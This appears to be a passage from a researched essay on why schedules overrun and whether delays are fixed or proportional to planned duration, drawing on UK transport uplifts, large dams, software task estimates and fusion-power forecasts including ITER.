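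Suppose ten past projects overran by −5%, 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 150%. Eight overran by 45% or less, so the allowance for 80% certainty is 45%. It would still be 45% if the last project had overrun by 1,500%, so the allowance is stable but doesn't reflect how extreme the largest overruns are.

Britain's transport department has used the method for costs since 2004. Its 2020 update, the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, added schedules. The percentages below apply at final approval and come from projects around the world:

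| Project type | Projects with schedule data | Schedule allowance, 50% certainty | Schedule allowance, 80% certainty | Cost allowance, 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 60% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 62% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 84% |

A railway approved in January 2027 with a six-year schedule would be due to open in January 2033. For even odds of opening on time, its planners would add 20%, extending the schedule to 7.2 years and moving the opening to March 2034. For 80% certainty they would add 61%, extending it to 9.7 years and moving the opening to late August 2036. The same percentages would add five or 15 months to a two-year station rebuild, and 2.4 or 7.3 years to a 12-year high-speed line.

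This calculation assumes proportional slip. If the past railways had six-year schedules and slipped by a fixed delay, every new railway would need the same 3.7 extra years for 80% certainty. The proportional calculation would give the station rebuild only a third of that and the high-speed line twice as much.

The consultants who prepared the British figures tested the effect of planned duration only on costs. Average cost overruns rose from 13% on three-year projects to 20% on five-year projects and 30% on ten-year projects. The trend was no longer significant once they allowed for project type, and they decided not to split the classes by length. The allowances for earlier approvals, when lead times are longer, don't show how delays vary with planned duration either. At the approval before the final one, the schedule allowance for 80% certainty is exactly 17 percentage points higher than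 at the final approval for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, and buildings, which looks like one adjustment applied to every type rather than four separate measurements.

In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok tested their cost allowances by leaving out each project in turn and calculating its allowance from the others. Allowances meant to be enough for 80% of projects would have covered 14 of the 18, or 78%. A schedule allowance could pass the same test while being too small for most short projects and too large for most long ones, because the test only counts how many projects are covered.

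The method still did better than the alternatives in a comparison by Batselier and Vanhoucke, which the UK government report describes. Across 56 construction projects, reference classes gave more accurate forecasts of both cost and time than simulation or extrapolation from progress so far. The most similar class, projects from the same company, gave the most accurate forecasts. But a percentage allowance can easily be more accurate than a planner's optimistic estimate even if delays aren't proportional to planned duration.

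### Do longer schedules slip by more?

Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, notes that reference class forecasts of delay have always divided the delay by the planned duration, and writes that "there is no argument I am aware of that justifies that choice." The dams provide a direct test of this method.

Ansar and colleagues report a correlation of +0.23 between the logarithm of a dam's planned duration and the ratio of its planned time to its actual time. A higher ratio means a smaller percentage overrun, so dams with longer schedules tended to have smaller percentage overruns. Together with the averages, spreads and other correlations in the paper, this implies a slope of roughly 0.85 when actual time is plotted against planned time on logarithmic scales. The slope would be 1 if delays were purely proportional to planned time, and about 0.79 if every dam ran a year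 and a half late, which is about what a 27% overrun means for a typical dam in the set.

A fixed delay of about one year plus a proportional slip of about 8% fits best. A dam planned for four years would then take about 5.3, and one planned for ten would take about 11.8. The delay grows proportionally much less than the planned time, from 1.3 years to 1.8, so the overrun falls from 33% to 18%.

With 239 dams, the margin of error on the slope is about ±0.1, which is consistent with a pure fixed delay but not with pure proportional slip. But noisy planning can also push the slope below 1, even without a fixed delay. Ansar and colleagues did not keep planned duration as a predictor in their statistical model of schedule overruns. Overruns were larger in democracies, in poorer countries and for dams with longer walls, and smaller for dams with more generating capacity. Democracies did not take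 longer to build dams, so their larger overruns came from more optimistic schedules.

Cost overruns followed the opposite pattern, rising 5 to 6 percentage points with each extra year in a dam's planned schedule. For these dams, adding the same percentage to every estimate would therefore allow the longest projects too much extra time and too little extra money.

The difference matters for Pakistan's Diamer-Bhasha dam, Ansar and colleagues' example. Its planners expected it to take ten years, from 2011 to 2021. Adding the standard 66% gave nearly 17 years and an opening in 2028. But the average dam in the class was scheduled to take only about six years. With a slope of 0.85, the allowance for a ten-year schedule falls to about 52%, which gives an opening in 2026. If the delay were entirely fixed, it would be 66% of six years, or about four years, and the dam would open in 2025.

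The choice of country made an even bigger difference. The statistical model predicted a 60% overrun for Diamer-Bhasha in Pakistan and almost none for a dam of the same dimensions in the United States. A forecaster who focuses only on choosing between a fixed delay and a proportional slip can still be wrong by years if they use the wrong reference class.

### Love's objections

In 2018 Peter Love, a construction researcher in Australia, and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that Flyvbjerg's samples were not representative, that counting from the decision to build exaggerates overruns, and that the evidence did not show that biased or deceptive estimates caused them. Love's group counts from the award of the contract, when the design is more settled. In *Overruns in transportation infrastructure projects*, Love, Sing and colleagues blame overruns largely on rework, meaning work that builders have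 to redo because of design changes, errors and omissions.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that their critics had used inconsistent baselines and idiosyncratic samples and had mistaken a heavy tail for random error. They held that scope changes and complexity are real but that the root cause of overruns is planners' failure to allow for them. Flyvbjerg also argues that a contract baseline is misleading because contractors bid too low to win the work. A baseline set at the decision to build shows whether the people who approved the project had good information.

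The choice of baseline can also change what kind of slip a record seems to show. Suppose planners expect to take one year to award a contract and five years to build. Lawsuits delay the award until two and a half years after the decision to build, and construction takes 5.5 years. Measured from the decision, the project takes eight years instead of six, an overrun factor of 1.33. Measured from the award, it takes 5.5 years instead of five, a factor of 1.1. A record that starts at the award leaves out the fixed delay entirely. Flyvbjerg's baseline, the decision to build, is the right one for correcting a date that a government announces when it approves a project.

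Love's criticism of the sampling is stronger. The dams study covered only the 245 large dams, out of about 45,000, for which its researchers could find reliable records. As with IT, Flyvbjerg's group expects that the missing projects did worse, but no one can check that without their records. Lenders such as the World Bank also supplied many of the dam records, and the dams they finance may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to record-keeping.

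Love, Sing and colleagues (2013), in *Probability distribution fitting of schedule overruns in construction projects*, analysed 276 Australian projects and found that a four-parameter Burr distribution, which has a power-law tail, fitted the schedule overruns best. For contracts above A$51 million, though, the best fit was a beta distribution, which sets a maximum possible delay.

That doesn't show that big projects are safe from extreme delays. The study divided 276 projects among five size bands, an average of 55 each, and a flexible curve fitted to so few cases may end near the longest delay in the sample. On costs, the two sides disagree less than their exchanges suggest. *Determining the probability of project cost overruns*, by Love, Wang and colleagues, found that the best fit for the same number of Australian projects was a three-parameter Fréchet distribution, which also has a power-law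 tail.

### Why construction schedules slip

A construction schedule is a network of tasks, some of which can't begin until others end. In a small example from Vazquez, task A takes ten days, task B takes two, and task C, which has to wait for B, takes four. The project takes ten days, which leaves B and C four days to spare. If A runs three days late, so does the project, but the same delay in B doesn't change the finish date.

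A project with many such chains finishes only when the slowest one does. Early finishes on nine chains can't make up for a late finish on the tenth, so schedules slip even when the estimate for each task is fair.

A single court case or slow permit adds a fixed delay, and the one-year fixed delay in the dam figures is about what one such event would add. But a longer project may cross more jurisdictions and need more permits, and if the number of hold-ups grows with the project's length, the total delay becomes proportional again.

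Low productivity, by contrast, causes proportional slip. Work done on site seems more exposed to delay than work done in factories. In the dam data, projects with longer walls had larger schedule overruns, and projects with more generating capacity had smaller ones. Ansar and colleagues suggest this is because builders have to fit a wall to the local geology, while factories make turbines in identical units. Rework of the kind Love describes should also grow with the amount of work.

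Delays that spread from task to task can produce the extreme cases. A late task delays the next one only if it uses up the spare time between them. *Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) studied 77 real projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion and found that delays spread through the whole network of tasks, not just along the longest chain, which project managers watch most closely. According to *Local network growth* (2026), delays stay local below a certain threshold and can spread through the entire project above it.

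Delays spread between tasks by the same arithmetic as infections in an epidemic. Suppose each late task makes m others late on average. If m is 0.5, one initial delay leads to an average of two late tasks, counting the first. If m is 0.9, it leads to ten, and if m is 0.95, to 20. If m is 1 or more, the average is limited only by the size of the project. When m is close to 1, the number of late tasks per initial delay follows a power law, so two projects with the same planned duration and similar estimates can finish years apart because one had slightly less slack between its tasks.

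## Do software estimates miss by a factor?

Software developers estimate tasks every week and often see the result the same day, so their records are large enough to show how misses change with the size of the estimate. Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, has published and analysed several of these records. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) covers about 10,000 tasks that 22 developers estimated between 2004 and 2014 at Software in Partnership (SiP), which Cullum ran and which built back-office systems for the Lloyd's of London insurance market. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, five of them safety-critical. The newest record, in The Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026), comes from Kultrix, a small product studio in Ukraine,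 and runs to October 2026.

All three records are of hours worked, not calendar days, so a task's overrun factor is the hours it took divided by the hours the developer estimated.

### Single tasks

The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) reports that about 30% of estimates for short tasks are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. The last two figures match a log-normal distribution in which the median task is on time and σ is 0.69 (ln 2). A task estimated at ten hours is then as likely to take less than five hours as more than 20. This scatter is about twice that of the dam schedules.

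To see how misses change with size, Jones and Cullum fitted a line to the logarithms of SiP's figures:

actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

If actual time were strictly proportional to estimated time, the exponent would be 1. With an exponent of 0.87, tasks estimated at less than about two hours tend to overrun, and longer ones tend to finish early. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and those estimated at 100 hours took 63. Jones and Nichols found almost the same exponent, 0.85, although in their data the switch from late to early comes at about 15 minutes. A fixed delay can't explain this, because it would make long tasks late too.

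Noisy estimates can explain an exponent below 1. In one experiment, seven people unknowingly estimated the same six tasks twice over three months, and their two answers differed by 55% on average. When The Shape of Code allowed for that much noise in SiP's estimates, the exponent rose to between 1.03 and 1.07. This correction depends on the assumption that SiP's developers were as inconsistent as those seven people. Noise should also partly cancel out when many tasks are combined, and in Jones and Nichols' record the exponent rises from 0.85 for tasks to 0.94 for the work packages they belong to.

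Jones and Cullum also fitted lines to the median and the quartiles. The median line was actual = estimate, so at every size about half the tasks took longer than estimated and half took less. But the spread relative to the estimate grew with task size. On the fitted lines, the middle half of tasks estimated at one hour took between 0.8 and 1.1 hours, while the middle half of those estimated at 100 hours took between 38 and 174. A developer at SiP who wanted a safe margin would have needed to add a larger percentage to longer tasks.

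Some of SiP's long tasks finished early for reasons specific to the company. Cullum said the company kept rough placeholder estimates for big requests, and clients occasionally approved one before anyone had broken the work into smaller tasks. The team also learned to add 5–20% to its estimates after angry clients confronted developers who had underestimated.

Psychologists usually report the opposite pattern. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed studies of time prediction and found that people tend to overestimate how long small tasks will take and underestimate large ones, although part of this may be a statistical effect. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found the same for tasks of one to 15 minutes, with overestimates changing to underestimates at about two minutes.

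Much of the conflict comes from sorting by actual time instead of by estimate. The Shape of Code describes a survey in which 24,494 people guessed how long they had spent answering the questions. Those who finished quickly had guessed too high, while those who gave short guesses had guessed too low. The software regressions sort by estimate, so they are the right ones for correcting a new estimate.

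Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen asked people how much work they could do in a given time instead of how long a given amount of work would take, and the difference between small and large tasks reversed. A manager who asks what a team can finish by Friday should therefore expect a different bias from one who asks how long the job will take.

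Better preparation seems to reduce the scatter. Estimates and logged times are much closer together at Kultrix than at SiP. Oleksandr Padura, who runs the studio, credits a clickable prototype that his team builds with a coding agent and shows to the client before estimating. People with access to AI models logged about half an hour less per task, against an average of 5.6 hours. That makes them about 1.1 times as fast, and the speed-up is probably larger for those who used the models. Jones suspects that developers will respond by putting more into each task, so that it still fits a familiar round number such as two or seven hours. If so, faster coding will change how much gets done without changing the overrun factor much.

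### Hours worked and days elapsed

Errors in estimating task hours are a poor guide to release delays. Cullum says SiP never missed a release deadline in ten years, even though developers underestimated roughly 30% of their tasks. They met the deadlines by working overtime or releasing with fewer features.

Delays can also build up while nobody is working on a task. SiP's developers finished 51% of tasks on the day they started them, but the rest had a long tail. The number of tasks fell roughly in inverse proportion to the working days they stayed open, so about half as many took 20 days as took ten. Jones and Nichols found a similar tail in their largest project and could not fit a model linking the days a task stayed open to its planned hours. Nichols said that tasks open for more than a couple of weeks were usually too big or waiting for something. A two-hour task that needs someone else's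 answer can wait as long as a two-day one, so the wait is closer to a fixed delay than to a proportional slip, though its length is random.

### Why a list of fair estimates runs late

*Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) suggests that developers estimate the median time for a task well but the average time badly. As with the drives to work, only the averages add up to the right total, so a long list of tasks tends to run late even when each median estimate is accurate.

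Take tasks with one-week estimates, a median overrun factor of 1 and a σ of 0.69, the scatter of short software tasks. Each takes 1.27 weeks on average. If their misses are independent, the totals are roughly as follows:

| Number of one-week tasks | Median total ÷ sum of estimates | Chance of finishing within the sum of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.16 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.23 | 20% |
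| 30 | 1.26 | 5% |

Ten tasks with an estimated total of ten weeks will typically take a little over 12 weeks. The overrun factor rises with the number of tasks but levels off at 1.27, so for long projects the slip is proportional to the estimate.

The calculation changes if the misses share a cause, such as a programming language that nobody on the team knows well. In the extreme case, all ten tasks slip by the same factor, so the list behaves like a single task. It then has a 50% chance of finishing within ten weeks, but also a 16% chance of taking more than 20 weeks, compared with about 2% when the misses are independent.

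The most uncertain tasks dominate the total. In one of Bernhardsson's examples, seven tasks have the same estimated length, but three have a σ of 0.5, three have a σ of 1 and one has a σ of 2. The average total is 15.7 times the estimated length of one task, and the task with a σ of 2 accounts for 7.4 of that. He concludes that planners should look for the tasks they understand least instead of adding up estimates.

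Bernhardsson tested the idea on a public dataset in which the median overrun factor was exactly 1 and the average was 1.81. Like SiP's dataset, it has an odd spike at seven hours, so the two may be the same data. He then fitted a heavy-tailed curve in which the uncertainty varies from task to task. On that curve, one task in 100 takes at least 32 times its estimate, and one in 10,000 takes at least 55 million times, which is about 150,000 years for a one-day task. The average overrun factor is infinite. Bernhardsson loosely interprets such extreme cases as tasks that turn out to be impossible, but a dataset of this kind could not confirm the curve that far out.

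Some extreme task overruns are also bookkeeping errors. One SiP developer opened tasks for routine jobs such as checking logs and never closed them. One such task was estimated at 14 hours and eventually had more than 112 hours logged to it.

SiP's long tasks don't fit the model either. If developers had estimated the median and ignored the skew, tasks estimated at 100 hours should have averaged more than that, but they averaged 63. Padding and rough placeholder estimates can outweigh the effect of skew, so a planner should check a team's own averages before adding an allowance for it.

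### Whole projects

Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, studied 106 projects at the software company Landmark Graphics. The average project took twice its estimated time, and the worst took nearly seven times its estimate. The ratios of actual to estimated time fitted a log-normal distribution, although 106 cases are too few to rule out a power law.

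Little also tested the "cone of uncertainty", a term that Steve McConnell popularised in 1996 for the idea that estimates improve as a project advances. At Landmark, the relative range of uncertainty barely narrowed. If the time remaining is uncertain by a factor of two throughout, a team that expects to need 12 more months could need six or 24, and a team that expects to need one more month could need two weeks or two months. The possible delay shrinks in months only because less work remains. With proportional misses like these, a revised date needs about the same percentage allowance as the original.

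Studies of large IT projects mostly concern cost. In a sample of 1,471 projects, the average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six had an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. If the other projects had met their budgets, the average cost overrun would have been about 33%, so they must have come in slightly under budget on average.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, found a similar split in 1,355 public-sector projects. These are the median overruns:

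| Group | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Typical project | 0% | 24% |
| Projects over budget | 47% | 38% |
| Projects more than 25% over budget | 130% | 41% |

The typical project finished on budget but late. The 18% of projects with extreme cost overruns had delays less than twice as long as the typical delay. A forecast of completion dates based on cost overruns would therefore add no delay for the typical project and far too much for those with extreme overruns.

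Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar results in 5,392 projects finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate. In the most extreme case, a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. They fitted power laws with tail exponents of 1.3 for costs and 2.3 for schedules. With those exponents, a project that has already cost twice its budget will on average end up costing almost nine times its budget, and one that has already taken twice its planned time will on average take 3.5 times its planned time.

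The figure for costs depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 1.3, a project that had reached twice its budget would end up at six times its budget on average. If it were 1.1, the average would be 22 times. The exponent falls below 1 when the researchers fit only projects above a cutoff of seven to 19 times their estimated cost, so the most extreme overruns may have no finite average. The ranking that puts IT last among 23 project types is based on these costs, so it shows little about how late software will be.

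Neither group tested whether schedule slips grow with planned duration. For costs, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average overrun, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between short, medium and long projects. If Budzier and Flyvbjerg used actual durations, part of the increase is an artefact, because delays make a project's actual duration longer.

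### How one fault can spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme cost overruns come from dependencies between the parts of an IT system, because a change to one part can force changes to others. They simulated projects with 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half the components had no others depending on them, 150 had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each run, a random component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units, and the same overrun then spread to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

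After 5,000 runs, the most expensive projects followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, close to the 1.3 found for real projects. The initial overrun was equally likely to take any value in its range, so the heavy tail came from the links between components.

The simulation shows that dependencies could produce such a tail, but its settings make large cascades likely. The components had 450 links, an average of 1.5 each, and above an average of one, a single fault can spread through most of a project. The simulated overruns were also much larger than real ones. Their power law begins at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on actual projects.

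If the mechanism is right, it would help explain why schedules have a thinner tail than costs. Suppose a fault forces 20 teams to redo a month of work each. The cost rises by 20 team-months, but if the teams work in parallel, the project finishes only one month later. The delays add up only when the repairs have to happen one after another.

### Hofstadter's law

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a joke law that work always takes longer than people expect, even if they allow for the law. Read literally, it means that no correction is ever enough, but planners can correct for a stable slip, whether fixed or proportional. If projects typically take 1.5 times their estimates, a planner who multiplies estimates by 1.5 will be late only about half the time.

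The law can seem true for a while if planners keep revising dates without learning the factor. Suppose the remaining work always takes twice as long as the team currently estimates. A project estimated at 12 months then needs 24. At month 12 the team thinks it has six months left, at month 18 it thinks three, and at month 21 it thinks six weeks. It misses every date it announces, but each miss is half as long as the one before. Partial corrections have a similar effect. If similar jobs each take 20 weeks and planners correct half of their error after each one, their estimates go from ten weeks to 15 and then 17.5, always too short but by less each time.

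The law can hold forever only if the work grows with the time allowed. If a ten-week plan takes 15 weeks, a 15-week plan for the same job takes 22.5, and so on, no estimate will ever be long enough. Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, describes something like this. The SiP data hint at it, since 44% of tasks with one-hour estimates took exactly one hour. But developers might also have worked faster to finish within the hour or filled the last few minutes with small chores, and The Shape of Code found no way to tell these explanations apart from recorded times.

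A heavy tail would contradict the law's "always". When the tail exponent is 1 or below, planners have no stable average to allow for. The median still exists, though, and a planner who allows for the median will be early about half the time.

Evidence is mixed on whether repeated correction makes estimates more accurate. These Are Systems' *Task estimation* describes a team that had already missed its estimates and was trying hard to do better, but still underestimated by a factor of about 1.6 on average. The Shape of Code reports that developers' accuracy doesn't improve with practice. But SiP's developers, who reviewed their misses every week and faced their clients in person, moved towards overestimating. The two people Jones and Cullum identified as consistent underestimators worked in client management and sales, where nobody reviewed their estimates.

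## Has fusion power always stayed the same distance away?

Fusion power plants would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. Governments have funded research on them since the 1950s, and an old joke holds that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Taken literally, the joke means that the predicted wait never shrinks and fusion never arrives, which fits neither a fixed delay nor a proportional slip.

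### Forecasts since 1986

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away, using 45 articles and reports published between 1986 and 2022. They recorded how many years away each source put fusion, taking the midpoint of any range. They separated estimates for the first demonstration plant to send fusion power to the grid from estimates for the first commercial plant. They then fitted a straight line, which assumes constant progress, and a curve, which allows the pace to change.

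| | Demonstration plant | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the straight line | −0.2521 | −0.4319 |
| Implied overrun factor | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Year the line reaches zero | 2105 | 2100 |
| Variation the line explains | 7% | 8% |
| Variation the curve explains | 34% | 45% |
| Longest wait on the curve | 29 years, in 2006 | 53 years, in 2001 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the regression table match the order above, in which the wait for commercial fusion fell faster, by 4.3 years per decade.

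The overrun factors depend on the wait continuing to fall in a straight line, but the evidence for these trends is weak. Neither slope differs significantly from zero (p = 0.21 and 0.17). The p-values imply a 95% range of about −1.05 to +0.19 for the commercial slope, so the data are consistent with a commercial plant that is on schedule and with one that is receding. The overrun factor for the demonstration plant could be as low as 1.5, and its range has no upper limit. The lines also imply that the first commercial plant will open five years before the demonstration plant.

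Eleven of the 26 commercial entries aren't really forecasts but versions of the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". Takeda and his co-authors included them on the grounds that people who repeat a number probably believe it. The number in the joke fell from 50 in the entries from 1996 to 2011 to 40 in 2014 and 2015, and to 30 from 2018 to 2020, so part of the measured progress is a change in the joke. Without those 11 entries, the commercial slope is about −0.6 and the overrun factor about 1.7, with an even wider margin of error. One of the demonstration entries is a date for the first sustained fusion reaction, a much easier milestone than a plant that supplies the grid.

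The curves fit better, and Takeda and colleagues use them to conclude that the joke is wrong. On the demonstration curve, fusion was 19.3 years away in about 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. The predicted date therefore moved from 2011 to 2030 between 1992 and 2002, reached 2040 by 2012, and was still 2040 in 2022.

The curve is no safer to extrapolate than the line. It bends down so fast that it reaches zero in about 2031, nine years before the date researchers were giving in 2022. The line, fitted to the same 23 forecasts, reaches zero in 2105.

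In *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, Rafelski and Steinmetz plot predictions made between 1986 and 2025, with a straight line for each of the same two milestones. They conclude that a conventional magnetic fusion reactor will not be available in the foreseeable future. Their plot is probably not independent evidence, because they took the points from other people's compilations and may have used many of the same forecasts. Their conclusion also relies on straight lines, which miss the change in the 2000s. They favour other approaches, and expect a reactor unrelated to ITER, the large international experiment in France, to be working by 2039.

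### A wait as long as the programme's age

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls that the expected wait for a reactor grew during his 60 years in plasma physics. He heard that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. By 2022, he thought a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away.

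If the wait always equals the programme's age, it grows by a year every year, and the predicted date moves two years later. For a programme that began in 1951, a forecast made in 1961 would give 1971, and one made in 1981 would give 2011. Gott's rule also gives a median wait equal to the programme's age. Turchi suggests that optimism drives predictions while a technology is still exploratory, because there are few hard facts to go on. Engineers used to tell the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which now drives hundreds of spacecraft. They could build and test thrusters quickly, so they learned how fast they were progressing. Fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that.

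Turchi was relying on memory, but *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists many official American dates. The table compares them with the age of the programme, which began in 1951.

| Year | Age of programme | Milestone and date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 23 | Demonstration reactor, late 1990s | About 24 |
| 1976 | 25 | Demonstration reactor, 2005–2010 | 29–34 |
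| 1980 | 29 | Demonstration reactor, 2000 | 20 |
| 1984 | 33 | Practical fusion power | 40–50 |
| 1990 | 39 | Commercial fusion, 2025 | 35 |
| 2000 | 49 | Commercial plant at existing budgets | Up to 50 |

These dates fit Turchi's pattern better than they fit a constant 30 years. But the first three are for a demonstration reactor and the last three for practical or commercial power, so some of the increase comes from the change of milestone. The pattern also seems to have ended. In 2022, when the programme was 71 years old, researchers forecast that a demonstration plant was, on average, about 18 years away.

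The dates receded even though the machines were improving, because forecasters had underestimated how far there was to go. Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks, doughnut-shaped magnetic devices, rose by a factor of nearly a trillion in 30 years. The best tokamak still produced only about 0.6 times the power used to heat its fuel, while a working reactor must produce more than ten times its heating power.

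### Forecasts that depended on money

Fusion researchers often reply that their forecasts were conditional on funding that never came. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, argues that governments funded the work at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history, and that budgets collapsed once energy prices fell in the late 1980s.

The best evidence is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, then the US government's energy research agency. Its planners noted that others would decide the budget, so they gave a date for each of five funding levels, which they called Logics. The costs are in 1978 dollars and run from the 1978 budget year to the start of the demonstration reactor.

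| Level of funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No figure |
| Logic II: moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II costs more than Logic III because a slower programme has to pay its laboratories for longer.

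According to Rowberg's figures, Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars between 1978 and 1998. That was 29% of what Logic III required for those years and about 41% of what Logic II required. In 1995, Congress provided the equivalent of about $168 million, while Logic III required $1,041 million. The actual budget was closest to Logic I, and ERDA had warned that at that pace a practical reactor might never be built.

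If Logic III's cost estimate was right, covering it at Congress's average annual spending over those 21 years would have taken about 72 years, or 3.4 times as long as planned. At the 1998 rate, covering the remaining $11 billion would have taken another 111 years. A shortage of money can therefore delay a milestone by a proportional factor, though the factor depends on which year's budget is assumed to continue.

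A conditional forecast isn't wrong just because its condition wasn't met. Nobody tested the claim that $15.5 billion would buy a reactor by 1998, so a record of forecasts should mark it as void, neither right nor wrong. But someone planning a power grid in 1976 needed to know when fusion would arrive, which also depended on whether Congress would fund it. Anyone who relied on the 1998 date was forecasting the budget as well as the physics, and got the budget wrong.

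In 1976, after the administration chose a slower pace with tighter budgets, ERDA officials told Congress that a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. Fifty years later there is still no such reactor, so the overrun factor is at least 1.5 even against the later date. Budgets eventually fell below that slower plan too, so this forecast doesn't separate delays caused by physics from those caused by funding either.

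Full funding might not have delivered a reactor on time. ERDA's date for Logic III could slip from 1998 to 2004 if researchers needed more information before choosing a design in 1979. That year GAO, Congress's auditing office, warned that it was premature to assume researchers had identified all the problems.

Delays may also have reduced funding. Rowberg thinks Congress's attitude changed in the 1980s, when it realised that a commercial plant was still several decades away. It stopped mentioning target dates, and its financial support declined. If slow progress cuts budgets and smaller budgets slow progress, the funding shortfall was partly a result of the delays, and a forecaster should expect some shortfall again.

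### Rose, Hillis and Moses

In February 1968 the physicist David Rose predicted that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years, and that fusion might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Temming revisits this forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. The forecast implies that fusion would reach the grid between 1993 and 2003, a lead time of 25 to 35 years. Almost 59 years have now passed, so the overrun factor is at least 2.4 for the early date and 1.7 for the late one.

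In 2010 Danny Hillis, an inventor and co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, bet that by the end of 2020 an experiment would show a controlled fusion reaction "producing more harnessable energy than was used to ignite it." Long Now reports that the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, achieved ignition in December 2022. Depending on the month he made the bet, Hillis had allowed 10 to 11 years and the result took 12 to 13, which is about 1.2 times as long in either case.

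The result also depends on how the energy is counted. The laboratory compared the energy from the reaction with the energy its lasers delivered, not with the much larger amount of electricity the lasers used. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed. By that stricter test, Hillis's milestone has still not been reached after 16 years.

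In 2010, the National Ignition Facility's director, Ed Moses, said that the laboratory's approach could produce "clean fusion power this decade". This was a much bolder forecast than Hillis's, because it was for useful power rather than one successful experiment. The two forecasts had about the same lead time, but Moses's overrun factor is already at least 1.6 and still rising.

Hillis said afterwards that he often predicts the direction of technology correctly but is surprised by how long it takes, because progress in one area competes with everything else going on in the world.

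### ITER's schedule

ITER is a tokamak that 35 nations are building to prove that large-scale fusion is feasible. Its most important milestone is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its full-power experiments. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives the original dates and those set in July 2010, and Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) gives those set in 2016.

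| Schedule | First operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 | – |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| June 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

In the 14 years after July 2010, ITER's planned date for deuterium–tritium operation moved 12 years later. The remaining wait shrank by less than two years, which implies an overrun factor of about eight if the trend continues. But the date slipped in two jumps, of eight years and four, so the factor depends heavily on when the next jump comes. When Becoulet presented ITER's 2024 schedule, he blamed late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Covid was a one-off delay, but unrealistic planning could also delay later stages.

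The first-operation dates overstate ITER's latest slip. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that in the 2016 plan, first operation meant a brief test at 100 kiloamperes, followed by years of further assembly. In the 2024 plan, it means research at 15 megaamperes, 150 times the current, with many more components in place. Milestones that kept their meaning slipped less. Full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium–tritium operation from 2035 to 2039. Measured from 2016, their overrun factors are about 1.18 and 1.21, which fit a proportional slip of 20% and a fixed delay of three or four years equally well.

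ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of its 2024 schedule, and that installing the sections of the reactor vessel was the critical path. In July 2026, builders installed the sixth of nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Counting from June 2024, they finished in about 25 months what should have taken about 31, an overrun factor of 0.8. If the whole schedule sped up by that proportion, deuterium–tritium operation would begin in about 2036. If the gain is a one-off, it will begin only six months early. The fixed gain is the safer assumption, since fast assembly is little evidence that the years of testing that follow will also go quickly. Either way, ITER would still take more than 1.5 times as long as the 2010 schedule allowed.

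### Company dates in late 2026

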